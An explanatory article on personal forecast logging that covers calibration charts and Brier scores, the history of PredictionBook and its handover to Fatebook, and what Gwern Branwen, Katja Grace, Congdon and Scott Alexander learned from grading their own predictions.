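# Personal prediction logging: PredictionBook, Fatebook and published yearly scorecards

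## What is prediction logging, and how do PredictionBook and Fatebook work?

Prediction logging is the practice of writing down forecasts with probabilities attached, later recording whether the events happened, and comparing the outcomes with the probabilities. The log can be a text file, a spreadsheet, a blog post or an account on a website, and the predictions can be about anything from elections and scientific results to whether a parcel will arrive by Friday. The practice is popular in the rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers and readers who want to reason more accurately and gather around the forum LessWrong. Programmers close to that community built two websites for logging predictions, first PredictionBook and then Fatebook. Some of the community's writers, most notably the blogger Scott Alexander, also publish a list of predictions each year and grade it publicly after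 the year ends.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Most people who keep a log want to check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. One forecast is not enough to check this, because an event given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten, so the check requires many forecasts.

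Forecasters usually review their past predictions with a calibration chart. They sort the predictions into bins, one for everything at about 60%, another for everything at about 70% and so on, and plot each bin's stated probability against the share of its events that happened. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, which makes the line flatter than the diagonal. For example, events given a 90% chance might happen 75% of the time, and events given a 10% chance might happen 25% of the time. An underconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 50%, which makes the line steeper. Small bins are noisy. With ten forecasts in the 70% bin, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated person could easily see five of the ten events happen, or nine.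 With a hundred forecasts in the bin, the standard error drops below 5 points.

The other common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Here is a log with three lines in it:

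| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 70% | Did not happen | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 20% | Did not happen | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04)/3 = 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from the second line, because squaring gives large gaps much more weight than small ones. A person who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25, since every gap is 0.5. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls this person a "fence-sitter". The three-line log beats the fence-sitter, but three forecasts are far too few to mean anything. Squared probabilities are also hard to think in, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes taking the square root of the score, subtracting that from 1 and reading the result as a percentage. On that scale the fence-sitter gets 50%, perfect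 foresight gets 100%, and the log above gets about 58%.

Good calibration does not imply accuracy. Someone who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about how any flip will land. The same can happen with predictable events. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster might say 50% every morning. Another might say 90% on half the mornings, when it rains nine times in ten, and 10% on the other half, when it rains one time in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09, where lower is better. Only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

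A standard piece of algebra separates the two qualities. When all the forecasts in a bin share the same stated probability,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + b(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared distance of the bins from the diagonal. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Both rain forecasters have a calibration error of 0 and face the same $b(1-b)$ of 0.25. The fence-sitter's discrimination is 0, and the other forecaster's is 0.4², or 0.16, which gives the 0.09.

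The last term makes scores hard to compare because it depends only on the questions, not on the forecaster. *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an earthquake whose true probability is 10%. A forecaster who knows that probability exactly can expect a score of 0.09, while the best anyone can expect on a coin flip is 0.25. So a person who sticks to near-certainties will have a much better average than an equally good forecaster who predicts more uncertain events. Two people's averages are comparable only if they answered the same questions, and the same problem affects one person's averages from different years.

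### PredictionBook, 2008 to 2023

People can log forecasts in a text file instead of on a website, and some LessWrong users said they prefer to. A website's advantage is that it draws the chart, computes the score and keeps track of due dates, which people who use a text file tend not to do.

Tricycle Developments, which then hosted LessWrong for free, built PredictionBook, the first such site to catch on in the community. According to its README, the programmers, by then called TrikeApps, later merged into a sister company, Bellroy, and the project became open source. The launch date is slightly uncertain, but when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, extracted 47,548 of the site's forecasts in 2021, the data went back 13 years, which fits a 2008 release.

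*Track your calibration* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a three-paragraph post by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced most of the forum to PredictionBook on 14 October 2009. Yudkowsky worried that users might not come up with good short-term predictions, or might not keep going when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". He expected rivalry to motivate them, with rationalists daring each other to put a number on record, and admitted that a colleague, Michael Vassar, had just beaten him at predicting a conference's attendance.

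A PredictionBook user wrote a prediction in their own words, such as "The new library will open by 1 June", and added a due date and a whole-number percentage, such as 65%. Unless the user marked the entry private, everyone could see it, comment on it and add their own percentages. Once the outcome was known, any user could resolve the prediction ("judge" it, in the site's term) as right, wrong or unknown. That verdict applied to everyone who had given a percentage and was used in each person's calibration chart.

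Free wording let people ask about anything. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, vets its questions and requires precise terms, which suits matters of general interest but rules out personal questions, such as one about a user's landlord. Free wording also led to vagueness, and the shared verdict did not work for predictions written in the first person. A user would write "I will lose 5 pounds before Jan. 1", others would add percentages for their own weight loss, and the verdict would flip back and forth as each of them judged it for themselves. One frustrated user with more than a hundred predictions on the site made everything private to avoid this, and so lost the comments and rival estimates that had made the site attractive.

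Limiting entries to whole-number percentages loses very little accuracy by comparison. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance has to enter 0% or 1%, and entering 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared gap. The rounding matters only to someone who wants to test whether the events they give a one-in-a-thousand chance happen about that often.

Users disagreed more about public forecasts. Several complained that they saw other estimates before making their own and drifted towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Others replied that a sensible forecaster ought to use what other people think. Adjusting an estimate after reading others may well improve the forecast, but it makes the estimate a worse test of the forecaster's unaided judgment. One user suggested keeping two accounts, one for gut feeling and one for the average of the listed estimates, and comparing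 their charts.

Letting anyone judge meant that a prediction could still get an outcome after its author had stopped using the site, but it also allowed mistakes. In the site's early days, newcomers pressed "right" on a future event because they agreed with it. Even experienced users were unsure what to press when something they had put at 30% happened. The answer was "right", because the word referred to the event. Pressing "wrong" would change the squared gap from 0.49 to 0.09. The open requests on GitHub, which hosts PredictionBook's code, include one from 2019 to make conflicting judgments more visible and one from 2021 to explain what right and wrong mean. Rethink Priorities raised a different concern, that self-judging with no rankings or prizes gives people weaker incentives than they have on Metaculus and might make their forecasts less accurate. However, people who aren't competing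 for a prize also have less reason to pad their record with easy questions.

Another complaint in the GitHub list, from 2016, is about the chart. PredictionBook folded it in half, so that a forecast of 10% counted as a forecast of 90% that the event would not happen. This puts more data in each bin, which helps when bins are small, but it can hide a bias. Suppose somebody says 90% about ten events and all ten happen, then says 10% about ten others and two of those happen. Events in both groups happened more often than forecast, so both points would be above the diagonal on an unfolded chart. The folded chart combines the two groups and shows the forecaster was right 18 times out of 20 at "90%", which looks like perfect calibration.

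PredictionBook was also slow and buggy. Saving a prediction could take ten seconds, and a user who entered "2029" as a due date in 2010 got a deadline two hours away, presumably because the software read it as 20:29. The developers said they would invest more if traffic grew, but users replied that traffic was unlikely to grow while the site was so slow. In 2011 a volunteer fixed a number of bugs and Tricycle sped up the database, which won some people back. Tags came years later and let users see whether they were, for instance, too pessimistic about money or too optimistic about friendships. In January 2023 users were still asking for tags to be displayed properly. After 2012, users steadily added about five public predictions a day. The site never became widely popular, but it kept a core of devoted users, of whom the essayist Gwern Branwen was by far the most active.

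### The handover

On 12 July 2023, Fatebook's developer, adam-binks (2023), told PredictionBook's maintainers in the GitHub post *Notice of related project* that he had built a similar site and a tool to import people's old predictions. The head of the maintenance team replied that Bellroy was moving away from Ruby on Rails, the framework PredictionBook runs on, and had few developers left who could keep the site's components up to date. He warned that the site might become insecure within a year or so. He had been meaning to look for someone to take it over, but he had tried Fatebook and liked it, and he urged users to move there.

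Commenters then discussed what data would be lost in the move. One user had written predictions as a group, with a shared opening such as "Event X will happen by" and a list of dates, and found that only the dates had been imported. The two developers fixed that. PredictionBook had also not been passing on the day a user resolved a prediction, so Fatebook's importer guessed it from the due date or the last update. The maintainer added the missing field, along with an option to download all one's predictions as a spreadsheet file. In logs imported before the field was added, the resolution dates may be approximate even though the probabilities and outcomes are correct.

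In August 2023 he gave notice that the site would become read-only at the end of the year, and on 10 January 2024 the team archived PredictionBook's code. The code is still public on GitHub, but the repository does not include the database of forecasts. Copies of many forecasts exist in the accounts of users who moved to Fatebook, in their downloaded files, and in the data sets of outside analysts such as Rethink Priorities and the blogger niplav, who used them to study how accuracy varies with the time to resolution. The old website may or may not still load in late 2026, and it is risky to keep the only copy of a log on a read-only site with ageing software.

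### Fatebook

Sage, a small American nonprofit, first made Fatebook for the workplace chat program Slack. Adam Binksmith, who had been doing a doctorate in human-computer interaction, announced the website version on 11 July 2023.

Fatebook's design addresses Yudkowsky's second worry, that people stop logging predictions. A user opens the page, types a question and presses enter. If the text contains a phrase like "by the beginning of September", the software fills in the date. When the date arrives, an email reminds the user to resolve the question as YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS. The reminders save effort and also help prevent a skewed record, since people who resolve only the questions they happen to remember may remember their successes better, and their charts would then overstate their accuracy. A drawback of quick entry is that users who write a question in five seconds seldom specify what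 would count as a YES. They can honestly resolve a badly worded question as AMBIGUOUS, but they can also choose that option to avoid recording a wrong prediction.

Questions on Fatebook are private by default, while those on PredictionBook are public by default. Fatebook users can therefore record forecasts about jobs, health and relationships that few people would post in public, and these may be the forecasts that matter most to them. But on most questions the same person writes the wording, gives the probability and decides the outcome with nobody else watching, so a reader who sees that person's chart has to take it on trust. In 2023 three developers also had access to the database, though they undertook not to look at users' questions unless a user shared them.

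On shared questions, Fatebook can hide other people's forecasts until the user has entered one, which addresses the anchoring complaint. This keeps each forecast independent, but it also means the user can't learn from the others first.

Fatebook shows a calibration chart and two scores. One is the plain Brier score, but the blog post *What is a good Brier score* points out that Fatebook doubles it, so it can't be compared directly with scores from sites that don't. The doubled version adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both answers, yes and no, which are always equal. Someone who always forecasts 50% therefore gets 0.5 on Fatebook, and the three-line log above would get 0.36.

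The second number is a Relative Brier score. The announcement of *Fatebook for Slack* mentions it without giving a formula. Such scores are normally the forecaster's Brier score on a question minus the typical score of everyone who answered it, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the group. If Fatebook calculates it this way, someone who scores 0.10 on a question where the group's typical score is 0.30 gets −0.20. This would remove much of the advantage of picking easy questions, since the rest of the group finds them easy too. The comparison doesn't work for questions that only one person has answered, and there must be many of those because questions are private by default.

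The plain score also affects what people log. *A complaint about using average Brier scores* describes a growing reluctance to forecast anything highly uncertain, which its writer noticed soon after starting to use Fatebook with colleagues. This is an especially bad side effect for a log, because people have the most to learn from uncertain questions. Sage seems to have seen the danger in part. When users of the Slack version asked for a team leaderboard, the developer held back because others feared that people would forecast for the sake of the score.

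In Slack, anyone in a channel can answer a question that a colleague posts there, and Fatebook at first took a simple average of the answers. Questions stay within the team, and according to the product page for *Fatebook for Slack*, a user can make a personal forecast by sending the bot a direct message. Fatebook also has a Discord version, and in February 2024 Binksmith announced a browser extension that embeds forecasts in Google Docs. Users can import a spreadsheet of old forecasts and export all their data. PredictionBook's history shows why export matters, since a forecast about 2040 may need to outlast the website where it was logged.

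Fatebook may decline as PredictionBook did. Binksmith has told users that he no longer spends much time on it, and *Sage Future*, the nonprofit's donation page, lists it beside other projects such as AI Digest, a series of visual explainers on AI. Users have started to build missing features themselves, as they did in 2011. One has been building a page that shows calibration in finer detail. Another, who found the mobile site clunky, made an Android app in two weeks with an AI coding tool. The app works offline and sends daily reminders to make and resolve predictions. At its release, it was not in Google's app store, so users had to install it by hand from GitHub.

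## What did heavy users learn from their own logs?

Gwern Branwen traded on betting markets before he used PredictionBook. In 2003 he mailed a $20 cheque to the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange where people trade shares that pay out if, for example, a given party wins an election. In 2004 he did well betting on George W. Bush against traders who, he thought, were confusing what they wanted with what would happen. In October he made the same mistake, sold his Bush shares to buy John Kerry's, and lost $5 to $10. He tells this story on his web page *Prediction Markets*, which also contains "1001 PredictionBook Nights", an essay on what he learned from logging forecasts without money.

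He joined PredictionBook in July 2010, he says, because free-form logging was the natural next step after markets and because he had recently left Intrade, a larger Irish exchange, over a change in its fees. The second reason can't be right as stated. According to his trading diary, he opened his Intrade account in 2010 and closed it in January 2011, six months after he joined PredictionBook, when the exchange began charging $5 a month. On his stake of about $200, he would have needed a 30% annual return to cover the fee. The fees may instead explain why he kept using PredictionBook.

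Markets had other drawbacks for someone who wanted to practise forecasting. Few of Intrade's contracts had enough traders to give a sensible price. A bet against a 10% long shot tied up about $90 to win $10, and the exchange paid no interest on that money. PredictionBook users can record a forecast about 2050 without tying up any money.

At one count, Gwern had registered more than 1,628 of the site's about 4,258 predictions, and 383 of his had been judged. He researched and wrote most of them himself, but he also copied forecasts from Intrade, old lists by Arthur C. Clarke and WrongTomorrow, a pundit-tracking site that later shut down without notice. He used more than 200 predictions about unreleased films and comics in the Japanese *Evangelion* series to test his interpretations of the story. In another 16 he guessed whether a pill he had taken in a blinded self-experiment was Adderall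 or a placebo.

Fewer than a quarter of these predictions had outcomes, so his early calibration chart left out most of his long-range forecasts. Forecasts that resolve early are also a biased sample, because a prediction like "X will happen by 2030" can come true in 2012 but usually can't fail until 2030.

### How Gwern sets a probability

Gwern divides a prediction into a specification, a due date and a probability. He tests the specification by imagining a version of himself with the opposite upbringing and politics, who suspects him of bias and will have to agree on the outcome. "Obama will be the next President" passes this test, but "The globe will warm by 1°F" fails because it leaves unclear where, by when, and whether 0.9°F counts. Gwern corrects it to say that average temperatures will rise by at least 1.0°F according to the next report of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The due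 date is usually easy to set. For open-ended forecasts about a person, such as whether someone will win a Nobel Prize, he bases it on their life expectancy.

He starts estimating a probability with base rates, preferably several. To predict whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon within a year, he would check how often it has done so over the past one, ten and twenty years, how often nuclear powers test in general, and how often North Korea goes through its cycles of threats and negotiation.

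His worked example is a prediction from 2011 that a level-7 nuclear accident, the worst rating on the international scale, would take place by the end of 2020. Fukushima had just happened, and a gut estimate might have been 50% or 60%. But Chernobyl and Fukushima were the only two level-7 accidents in more than forty years, or about one every twenty years. Over the nine years left, that gives an expected 0.45 accidents. If accidents strike at random, the chance of at least one is

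$$1 - e^{-0.45} \approx 36\%$$

Gwern rounds to about 40% and treats this as a starting point to lower for new safety measures and plant closures and raise for ageing reactors.

Even as a starting point it was probably too high. People count nuclear accidents when one has just happened, so the period they count ends with an accident, which inflates the rate. A standard correction leaves out the last accident, which gives one in forty years and a chance of about 20% over the next nine. No level-7 accident occurred by the end of 2020, though a single outcome is weak evidence about the estimate. Forecasters on Metaculus have since given much lower probabilities. The community forecast was 7% on Metaculus' *Will there be a major nuclear or radiological accident*, which ran to January 2022 and resolved No. A group of 341 forecasters put the chance at 10% on Metaculus' *Will there be a major nuclear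 accident before 2030?* (2021), which also covers about nine years. "Major" may not mean level 7 in either question.

Next, Gwern asks what a prediction implies about the present. In November 2011 he gave a 3% chance that at least one person would have lived to a confirmed age of 130 by 2025. He was optimistic about anti-ageing research, but the number bothered him. Anyone who would be 130 in 2025 had to be 116 already. He looked up the oldest living person, who was 115, so the event was impossible regardless of advances in medicine.

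The same check rules out a 2010 forecast that within ten years at least half of Chinese babies would undergo embryo selection or genetic modification for intelligence. That would involve at least nine million pregnancies a year and require hundreds of thousands of trained doctors and technicians. Training them takes years, so the programme should already have been visible, but it wasn't.

Some predictions come true only if several steps all happen. To become president in 2016, Hillary Clinton had to leave the State Department, run, win the nomination and win the election. Few nominees have better than even odds of winning, so in 2012 Gwern would have started at 50% and worked down to a few per cent. Clinton won the nomination but lost the election. He contrasts this with someone who put 80% on a scenario with six parts: Obama wins re-election, a Middle East peace deal follows, it creates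 two states, and Clinton then runs, becomes the nominee and wins. For the whole scenario to be 80% likely, each part would need to be about 96% likely, given that the earlier ones had happened.

This method can also make a forecaster far too sceptical. Any outcome looks unlikely if the forecaster splits it into enough steps and doubts each one slightly. A hundred steps at 99% each multiply out to 37%. Gwern quotes the writer Steven Kaas, who joked that walking takes dozens of muscles working together, so anyone who thinks they can walk must be committing a fallacy. The method also gives too low an answer when there is more than one route to the outcome, so that missing a step doesn't prevent it.

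Listing the alternatives side by side helps because comparing them is easier than picking a number in isolation. Someone with no feeling for 52.5% may still be sure that Obama was more likely than McCain to win in 2008. Gwern's list for that election is Obama 52.5%, McCain 47.3% and Ralph Nader 0.2%. He includes Nader to illustrate that people forget options.

Listing the ways an event could happen, but not the ways it could fail to happen, produces a probability that is too high, the opposite of the error caused by splitting. Suppose forecasters discussing Iran start with the ways it might be attacked. They give an Israeli air strike 15%, covert action 5% and an American air strike 15%, for a total of 35%. The total is that high mostly because nobody listed the ways Iran might be left alone. If they first divided the question into attack and no attack, they might give no attack 80% or more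 and divide only the remainder among the types of attack.

Gwern supports this with an experiment on car mechanics, described in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Some mechanics saw a diagram with seven groups of reasons why a car might not start, and others saw the same diagram with three groups missing. The second set of mechanics should have moved all the cases from the missing groups into "other problems", but they moved only about half.

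The probabilities in any list of outcomes must add up to 100%. This is worth checking because research that Gwern quotes found that most untrained people get it right with two outcomes, but more of them go over 100% as the number of outcomes grows.

Last, Gwern checks for wishful thinking. He asks whether people want the event to happen, whether everyone around him takes it for granted, and whether he has allowed for how slowly things move. When one side of an argument seems unhinged, he shifts his estimate slightly against it, perhaps from 50% to 55%. This check is the easiest to misuse, because partisans are poor judges of which side is being irrational. In October 2004 he lived in a liberal state where, he says, everyone around him was sure Kerry would win.

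### His verdict on himself

Gwern concluded that he was at first overconfident on predictions of 95% and above and underconfident on those between 60% and 90%. He calls these impressions subjective, and there is reason to doubt the second. A LessWrong user who read Gwern's PredictionBook chart found that events Gwern had put in the 60s happened about 51% of the time and those in the 70s about 60%, which is overconfidence. His forecasts in the 80s and 90s were nearly perfectly calibrated. Gwern replied that he had misread the chart, thinking the ideal was a flat line. His log kept growing, so both descriptions may have been true at different times. But even with 383 outcomes, a typical bin on PredictionBook's folded chart would hold about 64, with a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

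The chart also partly reflects other people's judgment. He told other users that on unfamiliar subjects he mainly took the existing estimates and moved them towards 50%, because people tend to be overconfident. Even someone who knew nothing about a subject could be well calibrated this way.

His other lessons come from particular misses. He knew about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, but kept committing it until he tracked his predictions. He was too hopeful about a fellow LessWrong user who was trying to get his life in order, and a five-year prediction failed within a month. He had also given only a 5% chance to S&P's 2011 downgrade of the US government's credit rating, and because he had written that down, he couldn't tell himself afterwards that he had seen it coming.

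The drawbacks were mostly the time and effort involved. Some entries took seconds, while others required considerable research. Writing a checkable prediction was often harder than assigning it a probability, and he found that most of his beliefs were too vague to test.

Gwern had also seen a suggestion that predicting one's own behaviour might help with keeping resolutions. The suggestion came from a randomised trial in which researchers asked half the patients to predict whether they would accept a hepatitis B vaccination. Among patients who saw many obstacles to getting the vaccine, those who made the prediction were more likely to get vaccinated. Gwern noticed no such effect on himself, but he hadn't tracked it carefully and had logged few routine tasks, so his experience is only weak evidence against the effect.

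The Good Judgment Project tested Gwern's forecasting better than his own log could, because other people wrote the questions and decided the outcomes. He could not choose easy wording or grade himself leniently. The project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited volunteers from 2011 for a four-year forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. In the first season Gwern ranked 28th of the 204 people in his experimental group, even though he once entered the opposite of what he believed about Robert Mugabe's chances of staying in office. In the second season he fell to 184th of 245. The organisers had switched to a trading interface that he disliked, and he had largely stopped taking part. He never saw his third-season results. In the fourth season he ranked 41st of 343.

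He finished in the top 14% of his group in two of the three seasons with a known rank. The explanation for the poor season is plausible, though it comes from him. The ranks suggest that he forecasts well, but they can't show that PredictionBook made him better, because he had been using it for about a year when the tournament started and nobody had ranked him before. First-season standings also depended on play-money winnings, which reward bold betting as well as accuracy.

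The project gave him a separate calibration test in the second season. He scored −3, meaning his average confidence was three percentage points below the share of questions he got right. That is slight underconfidence on average, but he could still have been overconfident on some questions.

### A thousand predictions in a spreadsheet

Katja Grace, a researcher and blogger, collected a thousand resolved predictions in a spreadsheet over four years. Most were about everyday life, such as whether lunch would include fish, whether a friend would seem sad, or whether her pay would arrive by 27 January. In *Calibration of a thousand predictions*, she separates 630 predictions mostly about other people and events from 370 that she had marked as being about her own behaviour.

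Across eleven bins, the 630 predictions had an average gap of 2.95 percentage points between the probability she gave and the share that came true. Of 45 predictions near 40%, 18 came true, compared with 17.28 expected from her exact probabilities. Of 80 near 70%, 55 came true, compared with 54.88 expected. She was astonished, because she had used almost none of the techniques that Gwern recommends. She chose most of her numbers by quick intuition, which she compares to adjusting a sketch until it looks right.

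Some of this must be luck, because even a perfectly calibrated person with 630 predictions spread evenly over eleven bins should expect an average gap of about 4 points by chance. Grace's result is therefore about as good as a log of that size can show, but the near-perfect bins don't mean she can tell 69% from 70%. She also reports no Brier score, which would help show how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones.

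A commenter on Grace's post raised another possibility, that opposite errors at different times could cancel out. Suppose a forecaster says 80% about 30 events and only 18 happen. She notices, overcorrects, and starts saying 80% about things that are nearly certain, so 38 of the next 40 happen. Her record at 80% is now 56 out of 70, exactly 80%, although she was never calibrated. A separate chart for each year would help check for this, though each bin then holds fewer predictions. Grace's post has only the combined chart.

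### Why it is harder to predict oneself

When Grace added the 370 predictions about her own behaviour, the average error for the whole thousand rose to 6.25 points, about twice what chance would produce in a log that size. She gives no separate figure for the 370, but if they made up the same share of every bin, their average error must have been at least 12 points. The true difference between the two kinds of prediction may be larger, because the other 630 include some unmarked forecasts about her own behaviour.

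She was generally overconfident about herself and did things roughly 15% less often than she expected. Optimism about her own plans would explain this, and it matches what Gwern found about his projects. Oddly, when she gave herself a 40% chance of doing something, she hardly ever did it.

Her tentative explanation is that the forecast changes the behaviour. A person who likes to be right and has written 40% next to a task has a small reason not to do it. Knowing this, she ought to write a lower number, which gives her a stronger reason not to do it, and so on. Grace tries to find the point where this stops, a probability that is still correct once she has stated it. If $f(p)$ is the chance that she does the task after writing down $p$, she wants

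$$p = f(p)$$

A made-up example shows how far this can move a forecast. Suppose she would do a task 40% of the time if she forecast nothing, and that writing down $p$ shifts the chance by half the distance between $p$ and 50%. Writing 40% lowers the chance to 35%, and writing 35% lowers it to 32.5%. If she keeps revising her forecast to match, it settles at 30%. If the shift is eight-tenths of the distance instead, it settles at zero. A forecaster who slightly underestimates how much she wants to be right could therefore write 40% when the correct forecast was close to zero.

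Grace doubts her own theory because, if it were right, her forecasts below 40% should also have been badly off, and they were fine. The upper half of the chart is also a problem for the theory, since writing 80% gives her a reason to do the task. That incentive alone should have made her do such tasks more often than she forecast, not less.

Logging a prediction does seem to give some people an incentive to make it come true. In the blog post *On Personal Predictions*, Congdon (2022) reports noticing this after keeping a prediction spreadsheet for a couple of years. Writing down a 20% chance of taking out the rubbish that day created a slight reason to leave it. Congdon had also given high odds to publishing more than 12 blog posts in 2022, had finished 11 by the end of November, and admitted that this was part of the reason for writing that one. The incentive can be overcome, though. Congdon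 gave running a half-marathon about a 30% chance, but joined some running groups, ran it in July and was pleased to be wrong.

For a year or two, Congdon hid the column of probabilities until each prediction resolved, to stop the number from influencing the verdict. But hiding it might also weaken the incentive. Congdon stopped hiding the column because doing so made it awkward to add new predictions, and Congdon rarely felt tempted to cheat on a verdict. Hiding the number would hardly help with a chore due the same evening, because the forecaster would still remember it.

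Congdon's 215 resolved predictions for 2022 also showed overconfidence in the middle of the range, where events given a 60% to 70% chance happened about half the time. If the predictions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold only about 20, and the standard error in this range would be about 11 percentage points, so this could easily be noise.

A forecast that nudges people into doing a task helps them get things done, but it makes the log a poorer test of their judgment. People can also improve forecasts about themselves by considering the right evidence. In a 1986 experiment by Osberg and Shrauger that Gwern cites, people predicted 55 things about their own future. Those told to consider what sort of person they were got 74% right, against 69% for people given no instructions. Those told to consider how often they had done such things before got 72%, a gain too small to rule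 out chance.

Larger personal decisions are harder to log than chores. *Grading your own predictions* (2026), a LessWrong post by a developer who sells an app for doing this, gives the example of choosing between a contract and some free time. Unlike "Will the contract be renewed within 6 months?", that choice has no set date or answer, and the person's view of whether it went well may keep changing for months. A tempting entry like "this will probably work out" never has to count as a miss. The developer makes only a handful of meaningful decisions a year, so the first ten outcomes would take about two years to arrive. The app draws a calibration chart after ten outcomes, with roughly one decision in each bin, and the developer asks readers whether ten is far too few.

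## What do published yearly predictions and their calibration charts show?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes Astral Codex Ten, published a list of predictions for every year from 2014 to 2021 and graded each list after the year ended. A reader of the economics blog Econlib (2017) counted 59 predictions for 2014, 55 for 2015, 99 for 2016 and 105 for 2017. Later lists had about a hundred each.

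The lists mix public events with Alexander's private life. For 2020 he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of re-election, SpaceX's Starship rocket a 40% chance of reaching orbit, and himself an 80% chance of posting at least ten tweets. He blacks out some predictions about himself and his friends, so readers have to trust his grading of those.

Alexander sticks to round numbers, which makes the bins easy to fill. After the year ends, he drops the predictions he can't judge and restates every one below 50% as its opposite, as PredictionBook did when it folded its chart. The table below shows how many predictions in each bin came true. The 2016 figures come from his results, as quoted in SquirrelInHell's *Prediction Calibration* (2017). The others come from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

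| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |
| 95% and 99% | 12 of 12 | not given | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 (two years) |

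Alexander tallies by hand, and his counts may be off by one or two. One reader disputed his total of 23 for the 80% bin in 2021. The published list has 24 predictions at 80% or 20%, two of them ambiguous, which should leave 22.

His predictions look well calibrated over the three years combined. The weakest bin is 60%, where events happened 53% of the time overall and less than 60% of the time in each year. With 59 predictions in that bin, the standard error is about 6 points, so the shortfall could be chance. Events he put at 70% happened as often as events he put at 80%, so these records don't show that he could tell the two apart.

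Single years are much harder to interpret. In 2016, 13 of Alexander's 16 predictions at 70% confidence were right, which he took as a hint of underconfidence. He admitted that this probably meant nothing by itself, but he had seen a similar pattern in 2014 and 2015. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 11.2 out of 16, so he got only about two more right than expected. A commenter at Econlib suggested that he raise all his confidence levels by 5 to 10 points. If he had still been following that advice in 2020, it would have hurt his results in what was already the worst of the three years.

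### The bad year

In 2020 Alexander was overconfident in almost every bin. Between 60% and 90% he made 78 predictions, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect this many to come true:

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.7 \times 21 + 0.8 \times 22 + 0.9 \times 19 = 59$$

He got 53. To see whether chance could explain a shortfall of 6, add up the variance $np(1-p)$ of each bin, where $n$ is the number of predictions in it and $p$ the stated probability, and take the square root:

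$$\sqrt{3.84 + 4.41 + 3.52 + 1.71} \approx 3.7$$

The shortfall is about 1.6 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss by at least that much, in either direction, in about one year in ten.

That calculation assumes the predictions were independent, and they weren't. Alexander traced most of his mistakes to two errors. He expected the Covid lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he didn't foresee his dispute with the *New York Times*, whose plan to print his real name led him to take his blog offline in June. The first error affected his forecasts about going back to the office (90%), restarting his regular Dungeons & Dragons game (95%) and travelling to Alaska (60%). The second affected his forecasts about a reader survey (90%), a book review contest (70%) and whether the blog would get more hits than the year before (70%).

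If ten predictions at 80% were independent, between 6 and 10 would usually come true. If they all depended on the lockdown ending by summer, even a forecaster whose 80% was exactly right would have an 80% chance of getting all ten right and a 20% chance of getting none right. Including one such block of ten among Alexander's 78 predictions would raise the standard deviation from 3.7 to about 5.3, making his shortfall an unremarkable 1.1 standard deviations. Nobody has measured how strongly his predictions were linked, but any plausible amount makes 2020 weaker evidence of overconfidence than the simple calculation suggests.

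Alexander had a more ambitious defence. Forecasters know that strange years will come but not when. If their probabilities are right on average, he argued, they should look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in strange ones. The arithmetic works. For example, if one year in seven is strange, and events given an 80% probability happen 84% of the time in normal years and 56% in strange ones, they happen exactly 80% of the time over seven years.

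His numbers fit only loosely. He put himself at 4% underconfident in 2019, a normal year, and about 10% overconfident in 2020. These errors would cancel out if two years in seven were strange, but he called 2020 the weirdest year since he began in 2014, which makes it one in seven. At that rate, they would cancel out only if he averaged less than 2 points of underconfidence in normal years. But with about 90 predictions a year, each year's figure has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so we can learn very little from the mismatch.

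A bigger problem is that people tend to call a year strange because they got it wrong. Many thought 2016 was strange, with Brexit and Trump's first victory, but Alexander was slightly underconfident that year. Adding all the years together would test the argument without labelling any of them, and Alexander wrote, "Remind me to check this sometime." In the three years in the table, he made 230 predictions between 60% and 90%, of which 168 came true against an expected 170.6. This is consistent with the argument, but it covers only three of his eight lists.

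### Do 50% predictions mean anything?

Alexander's readers have argued every year about his 50% bin, where the score depends on how he words each prediction. A 50% chance of fewer than 300,000 American Covid deaths is also a 50% chance of 300,000 or more. In 2020 he got 2 of 9 right, but with the same beliefs he would have got 7 of 9 if he had worded all nine the other way round. He conceded this in the results post excerpted in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *2019 Predictions* (2020), where he asked readers not to complain that 50% predictions are meaningless and said "I know this is true". He kept making them because he was unsure about some things.

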